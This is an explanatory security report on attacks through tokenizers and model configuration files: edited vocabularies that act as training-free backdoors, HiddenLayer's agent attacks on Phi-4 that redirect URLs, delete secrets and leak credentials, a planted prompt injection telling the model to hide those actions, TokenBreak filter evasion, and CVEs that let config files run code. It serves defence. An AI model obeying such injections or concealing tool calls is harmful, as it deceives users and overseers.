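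| Token received | Decoded alone | All bytes so far | Decoded together |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2 88 | � | E2 88 | � |
| 80 | � | E2 88 80 | ∀ |

Decoding the tokens one at a time and joining the results gives ��, but decoding them together gives ∀. The � is Unicode's replacement character, which decoders insert where bytes don't form a valid character. The output can therefore depend on whether a program joins the pieces before or after decoding. In mathematical terms, decoding is not a homomorphism, because a homomorphism *f* always satisfies *f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*).

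The vocabulary doesn't force a model to follow E2 88 with a byte that completes the character. The model could instead generate a token for an ordinary letter, or reach its length limit and stop. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary with at least one ill-formed token can produce ill-formed text, since that token on its own is an example.

The result applies to nearly all current models. Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 have byte-level vocabularies, in which any token can end in the middle of a character. Gemma 1 to 3 and Mistral use whole characters where possible, but for rare characters they fall back to a set of tokens that each represent one byte, and many of those bytes are invalid on their own.

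Serving programs that sent each token to the user as soon as it was ready ran into this problem. A user reported missing and garbled characters in Hugging Face's TGI in 2023. Firestone and colleagues traced the same fault and the same repair from there to vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang. The repaired programs work like this:

1. Keep the token IDs, and remember a recent point up to which the text was complete.
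2. When a token arrives, decode everything since that point again.
3. If the text has become longer and doesn't end in �, send the new part. Otherwise, wait for the next token.

With ∀, the program sends nothing after the first token and the whole symbol after the second. The tokenizers library now has a Rust version of this procedure. Before version 0.21.1, a wrong index in the function could make it panic.

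The repair works only while the program still has the tokens. Firestone and colleagues split the opening of the *Rigveda*, *agnimīḷe* ("I praise Agni"), after the fifth of its 12 tokens and decoded the two parts separately. The split fell inside the letter for *n*, and joining the decoded parts didn't restore it. Developers who test only English may never see this failure, because each English letter is a single byte. Firestone and colleagues' Serbian example also had no Cyrillic letters split between tokens.

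Programs that force a model's output to follow a grammar had a worse failure. Two of them, Synchromesh and SynCode, checked whole characters and had trouble with symbols and emoji. In a test where the model had to answer each of 100 tweets with one emoji, SynCode 0.2.0 crashed every time. Version 0.3.0 checks bytes instead and never crashed, though it chose the right emoji only 62% of the time. Version 0.2.0 would have crashed less often in ordinary use, where not every answer is an emoji.

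Dropping the invalid bytes would avoid both crashes and replacement characters, but the Unicode standard strongly discourages it because the text on either side joins up and may take on a new meaning. If a safety filter checks a model's output before another program drops the bytes, a forbidden command split by an invalid byte could pass the filter, and dropping the byte would then restore the command.

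## Edited tokenizer files that change what a model reads and writes

Rust's checks do not catch a tokenizer file that is well formed but wrong. A language model's weights hold a row of numbers for each token ID, and the model starts by looking up the rows for the IDs it receives. It ends by calculating a score for every ID in the vocabulary, and the program uses these scores to pick the next token. Anyone who can edit the tokenizer file can change the string an ID stands for in a text editor, without the further training needed to change how the model processes that ID.

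### A vocabulary with four entries

Suppose a model knows only four words, and an attacker edits one line of its vocabulary.

| Token ID | Meaning in the weights | Original string | After an encoding attack | After a decoding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | keep | keep | none | erase |
| 1 | delete | delete | delete, keep | delete |
| 2 | the | the | the | the |
| 3 | files | files | files | files |

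In the encoding attack, the attacker gives "keep" the ID 1, which the model learned as "delete". When someone types "keep the files", the tokenizer produces 1, 2, 3, and the model processes an order to delete them. In the decoding attack, the attacker changes the string for ID 0 from "keep" to "erase". When someone asks what to do with the files, the model correctly outputs 0, 2, 3, but the tokenizer prints "erase the files".

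Both edits leave traces. After the encoding attack, ID 1 has two strings and ID 0 has none. After the decoding attack, "keep" has no ID, so a real tokenizer would split it into smaller pieces. An attacker can avoid these traces by editing two lines to swap the IDs of "keep" and "delete", so that every string still has exactly one ID. If someone then types "keep the files" and the model repeats the order before carrying it out, the encoding and decoding errors cancel out, and the screen shows "keep the files" although the model is working on an order to delete them.

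### Swapped words before HiddenLayer

NVIDIA described both kinds of attack in 2024. In its example, an encoding attack, the attacker gives "deny" the same ID as "allow". The tokenizer may then decode that ID as either word.

An attacker who can't edit the repository or the downloaded copy may still be able to make the program use a different folder. NVIDIA also mentions placing a script in the startup folder of Jupyter, a program for interactive notebooks. Someone who can do that can already run code on the machine, so editing the tokenizer helps them hide but doesn't give them new abilities. The edit is hard to detect in logs that record only text, because they contain the words the user typed and not the token IDs the model received.

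NVIDIA didn't measure how models behave after such an edit, but Huang, Zhuo and colleagues had already done so in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023). They edited the tokenizers of older models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5 without changing the weights. To make praise look like criticism, they searched for tokens close in meaning to antonyms of words like "good" and "great". They then paired these tokens with the original words to maximize the total distance in meaning, and swapped each pair.

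| Task | Targeted words | Success rate | Loss of quality on clean text, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a text is positive | Good, great, excellent | 78% to 87% | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Finding names | USDA, Reuters, World Cup | 100% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Translating English to German | Bill, Hillary, Clinton | 100% | 0 |

One translation model turned "Hillary Clinton" into "Normale Person", German for "normal person".

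The perfect score for finding names is less impressive than it looks, because the model can't find a name that the tokenizer has already replaced. The test on film reviews was probably small, since every success rate for it is a multiple of 1/32. If it used 32 sentences, the three models' results would differ by only one or two sentences.

Huang and colleagues also made tokenizers add words. They split a name into invented pieces and swapped one for an existing token, so that the model received an insult next to the name. This doesn't work on "U.S.", which their tokenizer already splits into single characters. In tests on positive and negative texts, inserting three words usually worked less well than inserting two. Inserting three also did more damage to clean text, because the invented pieces turned up in harmless words.

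### One changed string in an agent's tokenizer

A wrong word matters more when a program acts on it. In an agent, the model can write a tool call, which is structured text that another program uses to run a command or fetch a web page. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, written for the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) used the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 to demonstrate three decoding attacks on agents.

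One edit changed the punctuation that separates "https" from the name of a website. Web addresses in the model's output then led through the attacker's server, which recorded each request and passed it on. Another edit replaced the string for a command that lists files with a command that deletes a file of secrets. The third changed the closing bracket of a list of tool calls, so that the tokenizer printed a second tool call before the bracket. Divyanshu used this second call to send the contents of environment variables, including passwords for cloud services, to the attacker.

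According to Divyanshu, the attack works with safetensors packages and ONNX, a format that stores a model as a graph of calculations, because Hugging Face's library reads `tokenizer.json` for both. In a GGUF file, the attacker instead changes the list of token strings in the metadata. In a safetensors package, the weights file is unchanged, so a checksum of that file alone would not reveal the edit. A checksum of a GGUF file covers the vocabulary too.

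These demonstrations don't include success rates or the number of attempts. A rate would be useful because a model can write the same text with different tokens. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a command with and without a space in front, and for a bracket joined to other punctuation. If the model uses a token the attacker didn't edit, the edited string doesn't appear. The edit can also show up where the attacker doesn't want it, such as after a bracket in code the user asked for.

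The attacks are also easier to notice than HiddenLayer suggests. In the command demonstration, the model's report to the user named the deletion command. To hide the redirected addresses and the second tool call, the attacker's server sent back a prompt injection telling the model not to mention them. The concealment would fail if the model ignored that instruction.

The claim that changing one string is enough is also doubtful. Replacing a string removes the original from the vocabulary, and judging by the source code at Docs.rs, Hugging Face's library should reject the file if a merge rule still refers to the original. The demonstrations probably needed more edits than Divyanshu describes, but these would be easy to make because the merge rules are in the same file.

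### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Divyanshu writes that any model derived from a tampered one inherits the edit, because fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task) doesn't regenerate the vocabulary. Holmes (2026) repeats this in *Tampered Tokenizers*, but neither describes a test.

Derived models usually keep the original model's tokenizer file. NVIDIA notes that hundreds of derived models may use one tokenizer. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) counted 67 distinct tokenizer configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the Hub, or about six models per configuration. But a tampered copy of a popular model affects only models built from that copy, and a developer who loads the tokenizer from the original publisher avoids the tampered file.

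Fine-tuning may weaken the attack, because the tampered tokenizer also encodes the training text. In the four-word example, the decoding attack removed "keep" from the vocabulary. A real tokenizer would split every "keep" in the training text into smaller pieces, such as "ke" and "ep". The model would learn to write the word that way and choose ID 0 less often, so "erase" would also appear less often.

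Something similar should happen after the encoding attack. Each "keep" in the training text becomes ID 1, so the model gradually learns that ID 1 can also mean "keep". A short training run with few examples of the word would change little, but a long one might largely undo the attack. The claim therefore holds for the file, but not necessarily for the attack. Someone could test this by fine-tuning a tampered model and counting how often the edited string still appears.

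Vocabularies also spread when developers transplant them from one model to another. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this, in which a model added a tag to the end of an otherwise good answer. The tag would let an attacker recognise systems that use the compromised vocabulary. The attacker could choose the tag's text because they controlled the string for its token ID.

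### Altered merge rules

An attacker can also leave every string and ID in place and change the merge rules, so that the same text takes more tokens. Verma and Zhang tested this for the security company Trend Micro and published the results in October 2025 as *When Tokenizers Drift*. They compared the official tokenizers of five small models with altered copies, using short sentences in English, Hindi and Chinese. They ran each version three times on a single computer or virtual machine without a graphics processor. For safety, they did not publish the details of the alteration.

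| Model | Tokens per character before | Tokens per character after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.321 | 0.681 | 2.12 times |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.321 | 0.641 | 2.00 times |
| OPT-125M | 0.321 | 0.731 | 2.28 times |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.321 | 0.671 | 2.09 times |
| tiny-gpt2 | 0.321 | 0.704 | 2.19 times |

The models all use essentially the same tokenizer, GPT-2's, so they start from the same figure and are not five independent tests. The differences after the change must therefore come mainly from how Verma and Zhang altered each copy.

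With GPT-2's altered tokenizer, 4,000 tokens hold 5,900 characters of English text, down from about 12,500. Verma and Zhang calculate that, at $8 per million tokens, a thousand requests of 1,500 characters each would cost $8.17 instead of $3.85. The $8 rate is an average for popular models, but a customer who pays a hosted service by the token normally can't replace its tokenizer. An operator who runs a tampered package would instead use more computing time. The extra tokens are mostly in the input, because the model itself selects the tokens of its answer.

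The 95th-percentile tokenization time rose by 8% to 40%. This is weak evidence, because the unaltered tokenizers were nearly identical, yet their times ranged from 77 to 411 milliseconds. Verma and Zhang acknowledge that virtual machine noise can affect such measurements, that their small test set doesn't represent every workload, and that results vary with the model family and tokenizer design.

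They also write that Chinese and Hindi saw larger percentage increases than English, but their own figures for GPT-2 show increases of 114% for Chinese, 112% for English and only 75% for Hindi. Hindi did gain the most tokens per character, because it started from a much higher number.

They claim that the model still "answers normally" but report no measurement of answer quality. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, gave three models 15 multiple-choice questions, split into tokens in many unusual ways. Accuracy fell gradually as the splits moved further from the standard one. *FragToken* (2026) describes an attack that trains the model to write its answers in more tokens, without changing the tokenizer. Training it on the smallest possible tokens damaged the answers so much that the change was easy to notice. An operator might overlook a mild change to the merge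 rules, but one that doubles the number of tokens probably makes the answers noticeably worse.

For their other demonstration, Verma and Zhang uploaded a copy of TinyLlama, a small chat model, with altered normalization rules that could replace common text with a command. In their customer-support scenario, a "yes" led the application to download a harmless file used to test antivirus programs. The attack worked largely because the application ran any reply that looked like a command. An ordinary prompt injection could have exploited the same policy.

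### Is this a parser vulnerability?

NVIDIA calls the problem a weakness in the tokenizer's implementation, because common loaders don't check that strings and IDs correspond one to one. That check would catch the "deny" example, where two strings share an ID. It would miss a swap, and it would also miss HiddenLayer's edits, because a new string with its own ID would pass.

A parser can't determine which string is right. The only other evidence in the package is in the weights, and checking it requires running the model. Huang and colleagues considered testing every uploaded model for suspicious words, but concluded that this would take too many resources and couldn't guarantee success. Comparing the file with a trusted copy takes far fewer resources and doesn't require knowing what the tokens mean.

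The flaw is therefore better described as a missing integrity check than as a parser vulnerability. The parser reads the file correctly, and no patch could make it reliably distinguish a malicious vocabulary from a legitimate one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizer manipulation under packaging, distribution and supply chain. Holmes argues that the remedy is to sign packages and verify them before use, though a signature doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

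Integrity checks also can't stop attacks that leave the tokenizer intact and change only the input. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026) describes TokenBreak, in which the attacker adds letters to words so that a safety filter's tokenizer splits them differently and the filter misses them. In the adversarial tokenization of Geh and colleagues, the attacker leaves the text unchanged but supplies an unusual, valid split of it into tokens.

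Attackers have already published malicious packages, but the known ones used other methods. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the Hub in November 2026. The scan found five malicious packages, which used altered chat templates and, in one campaign, a program hidden after the weights. Düzgün's detection tool checks for hostile templates and hidden data, so the scan provides little evidence of how many packages have an edited vocabulary.

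## Configuration values that make a loader download and run code

In some versions of Transformers, an edited `config.json` could make the loader run code even if the user had left `trust_remote_code` at False. This flaw, CVE-2026-4372, involved no memory error and didn't require any Python code in the model's own repository. Related defects in Transformers, vLLM and Diffusers also let a model package bypass the user's setting. An edited vocabulary, by contrast, changes the text that a model reads and writes but can't run code by itself.

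### From an attention setting to an import

A language model uses attention to calculate how much each token should influence the others. Several programs can do this calculation with practically the same result but at different speeds. The fast ones use kernels, which are small programs written for particular processors. Transformers 4.50.0, released in March 2025, added support for kernels that developers publish on the Hub as Python packages. A user selects a kernel by passing its repository name, such as `kernels-community/flash-attn2`, as the attention implementation, and an optional library called kernels downloads it.

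Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection*, by the company that reported the flaw, shows how that name could also come from a stranger's file:

1. Transformers read `config.json`, which consists of keys and their values, such as `vocab_size` and 32000.
2. It set a few known keys, then copied every other key onto the configuration object, the record in memory that the rest of the loader consults.
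3. The loader took the attention implementation from an attribute of that object called `_attn_implementation_internal`. If the file contained a key with this name, the loader used the file's value.
4. It checked whether the value had the form of a repository name, meaning two names separated by a slash, with an optional version and kernel name after them.
5. If so, the kernels library downloaded that repository and Python imported it.

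Importing the package is enough for an attack, because Python runs a package's top-level code on import. The attacker's code runs with the user's permissions, so it can read files such as SSH keys and stored passwords for cloud services. It runs before the loading call returns, and the model may work normally afterwards.

Each step makes some sense on its own. Transformers supports hundreds of architectures with their own settings, so copying every key in a loop saves its developers from handling each one separately. The leading underscore in `_attn_implementation_internal` marks the attribute as internal, but Python doesn't enforce this convention, and the loop treated the attribute just like `vocab_size`. The check in step 4 distinguished repository names from the names of built-in implementations, but it couldn't distinguish Hugging Face's repositories from an attacker's because their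 names have the same form.

The user's `trust_remote_code=False` had no effect because the kernel loader never checked it. The setting applied to Python code that defines a model, and Hugging Face had added kernels as a separate way of fetching code.

### Two filters and a gap between them

Hugging Face's developers already knew that a downloaded file shouldn't choose the attention implementation. Pluto Security found two filters for this purpose.

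When Transformers loads a configuration, it discards the file's value for `attn_implementation`, the public name of the setting, and uses whatever the caller passed instead. A second filter removes `_attn_implementation_internal` when Transformers saves a configuration, so that the internal value doesn't end up in the file. An attacker can bypass the saving filter by writing `config.json` in a text editor, and the loading filter doesn't check for `_attn_implementation_internal`.

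The filter for saving may have made the gap harder to notice. An obvious test of this code is to save a model and load it again, but the saved file doesn't contain the internal key. As with the memory error in SentencePiece, ordinary use doesn't produce a file that triggers the defect.

### What version 5.3.0 changed

In version 5.3.0, Hugging Face made the key-copying loop skip `_attn_implementation_internal` and `_experts_implementation_internal`, a similar setting for models that divide some of their work among parts called experts. It also made the loader refuse kernels from outside `kernels-community`, a Hub organisation it trusts, unless the user explicitly allows them.

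Either change would have stopped the known attack, but the second is stronger. Even if someone finds another way to put a repository name into the attention setting, the loader will refuse to fetch code from that repository without permission.

The accounts differ on how a user gives permission. Pluto Security names `trust_remote_code=True`, while *Loading kernels*, Hugging Face's documentation for the library, says a separate setting is required, `allow_all_kernels=True`. The documentation is the better authority on the current library, and a separate setting is also safer. Some users turn on `trust_remote_code` because they have read one model's Python files. If that setting also allowed kernels, they would be accepting code from any other repository named in the model's configuration.

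The kernels library later began loading only kernels from trusted publishers by default, according to Hugging Face's July 2026 post *🤗 Kernels*. To load anyone else's, the caller has to pass `trust_remote_code=True` to the library. Users also have to apply before they can publish kernel repositories on the Hub, which makes it harder for an attacker to supply the code.

A list of trusted publishers doesn't help if an attacker takes over a publisher's account. Hugging Face is therefore adding signatures that show a kernel came from an approved build process. An attacker who has only the account password can't produce these signatures. In July, users could check a signature with a separate command, but the library didn't yet check it when loading a kernel.

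### Denylists and allowlists

The loop in version 5.3.0 uses a denylist, a list of keys that it must not copy. Pluto Security recommends an allowlist instead, so that the loader would copy only the keys on the list. The two treat keys that nobody has thought about in opposite ways:

| Key in `config.json` | With a denylist | With an allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| `vocab_size` | Copied | Copied |
| `_attn_implementation_internal` | Skipped | Skipped |
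| A dangerous internal setting that a developer adds next year | Copied, until someone adds it to the list | Skipped |
| A harmless new setting for one architecture | Copied | Skipped, until someone adds it to the list |

Both lists will sometimes be incomplete, but omissions from an allowlist are easier to discover. If a developer leaves off a harmless key, a model loads with the wrong settings or not at all, and users soon complain. Everything still works when a dangerous key is missing from a denylist, so only an attacker has a reason to notice.

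An allowlist would be more work for a library with hundreds of architectures, and it would break some older packages with unusual keys. Transformers could reduce the work by building the list from the settings each configuration class already declares. *Release v5.5.0*, a copy of a later version's release notes, mentions corrections to these declarations "for @strict validation", so the library has begun to check configurations more closely. However, checking the types of declared settings doesn't in itself exclude undeclared ones.

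Ordinary configuration files contain some keys that begin with an underscore, such as `_name_or_path`, so banning all such keys would probably cause too much trouble. Pluto Security advises companies to reject only the unexpected ones before loading a package, which again requires a list of the expected ones.

An allowlist of kernel publishers is easier to maintain than one of configuration keys, because few organisations publish kernels and users can allow any others they need. Hugging Face therefore chose an allowlist, the stricter kind of list, for kernels, where it takes the least work and gives the most protection.

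### How many people were exposed?

Hugging Face introduced the dangerous code path in Transformers 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025, through a change meant to tidy up kernel loading. Version 5.3.0 removed it 187 days later, on 4 March 2026.

Pluto Security used download statistics from PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, to count about 232 million downloads of affected Transformers versions in that period. An affected version could fetch the attacker's code only if the optional kernels library was installed, and kernels had about 1.7 million downloads. Even if all of those went to computers with an affected version, they would equal 0.7% of the 232 million. The proportion rose over time. By the end of the period, kernels had about 270,000 downloads a week, or 2% of the 13.7 million downloads of affected versions in the busiest week.

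Pluto Security argues that the requirement concentrated the risk rather than reducing it, because computers with graphics processors are the most likely to have kernels installed and often hold valuable passwords and data. The point about valuable targets is reasonable, but the company's claim that kernels is the default in "every GPU-accelerated inference setup" is hard to reconcile with the package's low download count.

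Neither figure is a count of people, because an automated test system may download the same library hundreds of times, while a company may download it once and copy it to a thousand servers. Those exposed could also be affected only if they loaded a malicious package.

An attacker with a convincing package could probably have found victims. In May 2026, a malicious repository posing as an OpenAI privacy filter reached the top of the Hub's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Automated requests can easily inflate download counts, so the number of real victims may have been much smaller. Those victims had to run a script themselves, whereas exploiting CVE-2026-4372 required only that the victim load a model with the usual call.

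There is no sign that anyone exploited CVE-2026-4372. The official CVE record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), includes a CISA assessment from 26 May that lists no exploitation. This is only moderately reassuring, because a successful attack would have caused no crash or warning.

The CVE record also differs from Pluto Security on the affected versions. It lists every version before 5.3.0, while Pluto Security starts the range at 4.56.0. Pluto Security's range is more convincing because the company identifies the change that connected the internal setting to the kernel loader. Versions before 4.50.0 didn't support kernels from the Hub.

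The exposure figures depend heavily on the choice of range. Pluto Security's figure of 232 million downloads was about 35% of all Transformers downloads in the period, so the total was roughly 660 million. Practically all of those downloads were affected under the CVE record's definition. A company that relies on the record will also get warnings about old copies of Transformers that don't have this flaw, although they may well have others.

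### From the report to the public record

Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February 2026 through huntr, whose automated triage closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024. The company then contacted Hugging Face through a private advisory on GitHub. Hugging Face's developers opened a public pull request called "Fix kernels security issue" on 2 March and released the fix two days later. An attacker watching the project could have worked out the flaw from the pull request before users could install the fix.

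The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" among routine kernel fixes, without a CVE number or a severity. The CVE record appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Other projects have similar delays. By Pluto Security's count, fixed versions didn't overtake affected ones in weekly downloads until 5 April. Nearly three months after the release, affected versions still had 7 to 8 million downloads a week, about 23% of the total. The late record probably contributed to this, but many projects pin a library to an old version for reasons unrelated to security.

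### LightGlue

In CVE-2026-5241, the loader did check `trust_remote_code`, but it read the value from the wrong place. LightGlue is a model that matches points between two pictures. It relies on a second model, a keypoint detector, to find suitable points, so its `config.json` contains a smaller configuration for the detector.

ZeroPath's *Quick Look* (2026), an analysis the security company labels entirely AI-generated, gives a plausible origin for the defect. Some detectors, such as DISK, weren't part of Transformers and needed Python code from their own repositories. LightGlue's configuration class therefore had its own `trust_remote_code` setting, which defaulted to False.

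A setting of the configuration class can also appear in the configuration file. According to MITRE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026), the class read `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded file and passed it on when it loaded the detector's configuration. The values could then differ between the two calls:

| Call | Source of the value | Value in an attack |
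|---|---|---|
| Load LightGlue | The user | False |
| Load the detector's configuration | LightGlue's `config.json` | True |

The user chose False, but that choice was lost between these two calls. The second call received True and acted on it as designed. A safe default didn't help either, because a default applies only when the file doesn't set the value.

The most direct fix would be to pass the user's value down to the second call. Hugging Face went further and removed LightGlue's support for code from other repositories in version 5.5.0. Users lose some flexibility because a detector now has to be part of Transformers, but no value in the file can turn the feature back on. *Release v5.5.0* lists the removal among changes that may break existing programs, with instructions to drop the `trust_remote_code=True` argument, but doesn't mention a vulnerability.

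ZeroPath also reports a new automatic check that warns developers if code for a built-in model uses `trust_remote_code`. The check would prevent the same mistake in future models that contain a second model, if it detects the way the developer writes the setting.

The CVE record's description names version 5.2.0, but the record lists every version before 5.5.0 as affected. That range is too broad because early versions without LightGlue can't contain the defect. Anyone who updated to 5.3.0 because of the kernel flaw still had the LightGlue flaw. According to ZeroPath, the researcher Kim Myeong Hyun reported it on 26 February, three days after Pluto Security's report.

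### Two places in vLLM

In packages with their own Python code, the `auto_map` entry specifies which class the loader takes from which file. The entry can also point to a class in a different repository.

To load the class named in such an entry, Transformers calls `get_class_from_dynamic_module`, which downloads the Python file if necessary, imports it and returns the class. The serving engine vLLM also uses this function, and in two places its developers called it without first checking whether the user had allowed remote code.

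The first vulnerability was in a configuration class for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which process pictures and text. MITRE's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config* (2025), the record of CVE-2025-66448, explains that this configuration class loaded the class named in the `auto_map` entry and immediately created an object from it. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking package that pointed to a second repository containing the malicious code. Someone who inspected only the first repository would have found no malicious Python file.

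Corgea's copy of vLLM's advisory shows a line of code that stops the program if the vision section of the configuration has no `auto_map` entry. This check confirmed there was a class to load, but not that the user had agreed to load it.

vLLM fixed this class in version 0.11.1, but a more general path had the same defect. Before the server can load a model, it has to work out which class implements the model's architecture. MITRE's record of CVE-2026-22807 states that vLLM loaded `auto_map` modules at this point without consulting `trust_remote_code`, from version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0. OSV (2026) locates the error in two files. The code that looks up the architecture called a small vLLM function, which passed the request straight on to the one in Transformers.

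The user's choice was lost when vLLM called Transformers. Neither vLLM's small function nor the Transformers function it calls checked for consent, so every caller had to check first. Fixing one caller doesn't protect the others, and any new caller can repeat the mistake. A safer design would make consent a required argument of the function that runs the code, so that a developer who forgot it would get an error during the first test.

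CVE-2026-22807 takes effect when the server starts, before it accepts requests, so the attacker doesn't need access to the running service. The attacker must control the repository or local folder that the operator tells vLLM to load. Code in a downloaded copy still comes from someone else, although the name `trust_remote_code` suggests that the setting concerns only code from the internet.

The severity scores for these flaws are hard to compare. In each of the three cases below, an attacker publishes a package and waits for someone to load it, but the records rate this differently:

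| CVE | Route of attack | Complexity | Attacker needs prior access | Effect on availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Local | Low | No | High | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Network | High | No | None | 8.0 |
| CVE-2025-66448 | Network | High | Yes, limited | High | 7.1 |

The rating of "None" for LightGlue is hard to justify, because an attacker who can run any Python code can also delete files or stop the program. Pluto Security proposed a score of 9.6 for CVE-2026-4372, which Hugging Face reduced to 7.8. Differences of a point or two are therefore a poor basis for deciding which update to install first. CISA judged the technical impact to be total in all three cases.

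### Checks in the wrong place

Diffusers can also load Python code from a repository. ZeroPath lists CVE-2026-44513 as a bypass of the library's `trust_remote_code` check, which it says is inside `download()`, the function that fetches a package. The code runs later, when another part of the library loads the Python module.

A check in `download()` works only if every route to that module goes through `download()`. For example, if the package is already on the user's disk, the loader may skip the download and could then run the module without checking the user's choice.

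This explanation is plausible, but it comes from ZeroPath's AI-generated analysis, so it is less certain than the accounts of the flaws in Transformers and vLLM. It fits Rapid7's finding that the setting failed in older versions of Diffusers. If it is right, the remedy is to check consent immediately before the import, wherever the files came from.

Checking only before the import isn't ideal either, because the file has already been saved by then, as happened in CVE-2026-80047. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) warns that the file stays in the cache after the user declines and that a later load of a trusted model might run it, but doesn't describe a demonstration of this. The loaders for configurations, models, tokenizers and image processors already asked before fetching any code. Asking before both the download and the import would cover packages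 from the internet as well as files already on the disk.

Other safe settings in machine-learning software have also failed, including Keras's safe mode. Pluto Security compares its finding to CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch, where a crafted weights file could run code even if the user had set `weights_only=True`, which was supposed to restrict loading to plain data. In both libraries, the setting covered only the code paths its developers had in mind, and an attacker could get the same result through another path.

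### When a stranger chooses the model

These attacks normally depend on a user or operator choosing a malicious package. Some servers let a client name the model, so an attacker can choose the package directly. For instance, a service that compares models might load any Hub repository on request.

ChromaDB is a database that can search texts by meaning. It stores each text with a list of numbers that a model calculates to represent the text's meaning. The server may therefore have to load a model before it can process a client's data.

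In May 2026, HiddenLayer disclosed a flaw that let attackers without an account run code on ChromaDB servers through model configurations on Hugging Face, according to a news story on longform.social. An attacker could send the server a reference to their own package, without waiting for an engineer to find and load it.

The `trust_remote_code` setting records the caller's decision about whether to run a model's code, on the assumption that the caller also owns the computer. If a server copies the model's name from a request, the sender chooses which model to load. If the request can also set `trust_remote_code`, the sender also chooses whether to run that model's code, so even a loader that follows the setting correctly will run an attacker's code.

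A login requirement helps only if the server checks the login before it loads anything, and it doesn't protect against a customer with an account. The operator can prevent this attack by keeping a list of approved models and having the server reject every other name. Clients could still choose among those models, but the operator would decide whose code may run.

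## Configuration files that name functions to call

If a configuration file may name any function on the victim's computer, an attacker doesn't always have to supply code for the loader to download. The file can instead name a function in Python's standard library, which includes functions that delete files and start programs.

Developers put such names in files because a saved model can consist of hundreds of parts, each with its own class and settings, and the loader has to rebuild them all. The simplest way is to store the name of each class next to its settings, so the loader can look up the class and call it with those settings.

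### A square root in JSON

Suppose a loader accepts files like this one:

```
{"module": "math", "name": "sqrt", "arguments": [16]}
```

The loader parses the JSON, imports Python's `math` module, looks up `sqrt` in it and calls that function with 16. The result is 4.

The file contains no code, only two strings and a list containing a number. A JSON parser can produce only strings, numbers, true, false, null, lists and dictionaries, so a JSON file can't introduce a function the way a pickle file can. But it can still select which function the loader calls. If an attacker replaces the two strings with the name of a function that deletes a folder, and 16 with the folder's name, the file is still valid JSON and the loader follows the same steps.

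Many formats also allow an argument to be another record of this kind. A file could then calculate the factorial of 4 and pass the result to `sqrt`, which makes the file a small program written in JSON.

The dangerous step is the lookup. Transformers matches the `model_type` from `config.json` only against its own list of classes, but a loader that accepts any importable name can look up anything installed on the computer.

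### Keras before safe mode

Keras is a Python library for building neural networks, closely tied to Google's TensorFlow. It used to accept model descriptions in YAML, a text format similar to JSON. YAML files can contain tags that name Python objects to create. Keras read the files with `yaml.unsafe_load`, a function in Python's usual YAML library that looks up and calls the named objects during parsing. The library also has a safe function that rejects these tags.

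This vulnerability is CVE-2021-37678. According to the advisory text in Debian's *CVE-2021-37678*, the developers removed YAML support in TensorFlow 2.6.0 and in patched versions of older releases because supporting the format properly would have taken a lot of work. Removing it closed this route completely, but Keras could still load code from its other formats.

A neural network processes data in a series of layers. In Keras, a Lambda layer applies a Python function written by the model's author, such as one that halves every number. Keras saved this function as bytecode, the compiled instructions that Python's interpreter runs. Loading a model could therefore run a stranger's code, a flaw recorded as CVE-2024-3660.

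The remedy was `safe_mode`, a setting that the security company JFrog describes in *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025). Keras added it in version 2.13 and turned it on by default. It stops the loader from rebuilding a function from bytecode. But a Lambda layer can also name a function already on the computer, and safe mode didn't prevent that. The setting also didn't apply to HDF5, the older file format.

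### From any function to Keras's own

A newer `.keras` file is a ZIP archive with the weights and a `config.json`, which has nothing in common with Hugging Face's file except its name. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.utils.deserialize_keras_object*, a manual page, lists the keys that describe each object. A typical record looks like this, without the key for classes that developers have registered themselves:

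```
{"module": "keras.layers", "class_name": "Dense", "config": {"units": 64}}
```

It tells Keras to create an ordinary layer with 64 outputs. Before version 3.9, however, the module could come from outside Keras, and the name could refer to something other than a class. NVD's *CVE-2025-1550 Detail* (2025) states that an attacker could specify arbitrary modules and functions, with their arguments, even in safe mode. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) explains that the loader lacked a check and accepted any name that belonged to a Python function.

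An attacker still had to find a suitable function. When Keras rebuilds certain models, it calls each layer on its input to connect the layers, so the function in a Lambda layer runs during loading. Keras always passes a tensor as the first argument, and the file can supply only named arguments after it. Most functions that expect a file name or a command would stop with an error when they received a tensor. JFrog found a function in the standard library that accepted the tensor and would call a second function named in the file, which could be any function the attacker chose.

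Version 3.9, released on 4 March 2025, checks the first part of the module name and accepts only `keras` and three related packages. This excludes the whole standard library, including `math.sqrt` from the earlier example. But it still allows every function in those four packages, and nobody wrote those functions with hostile callers in mind.

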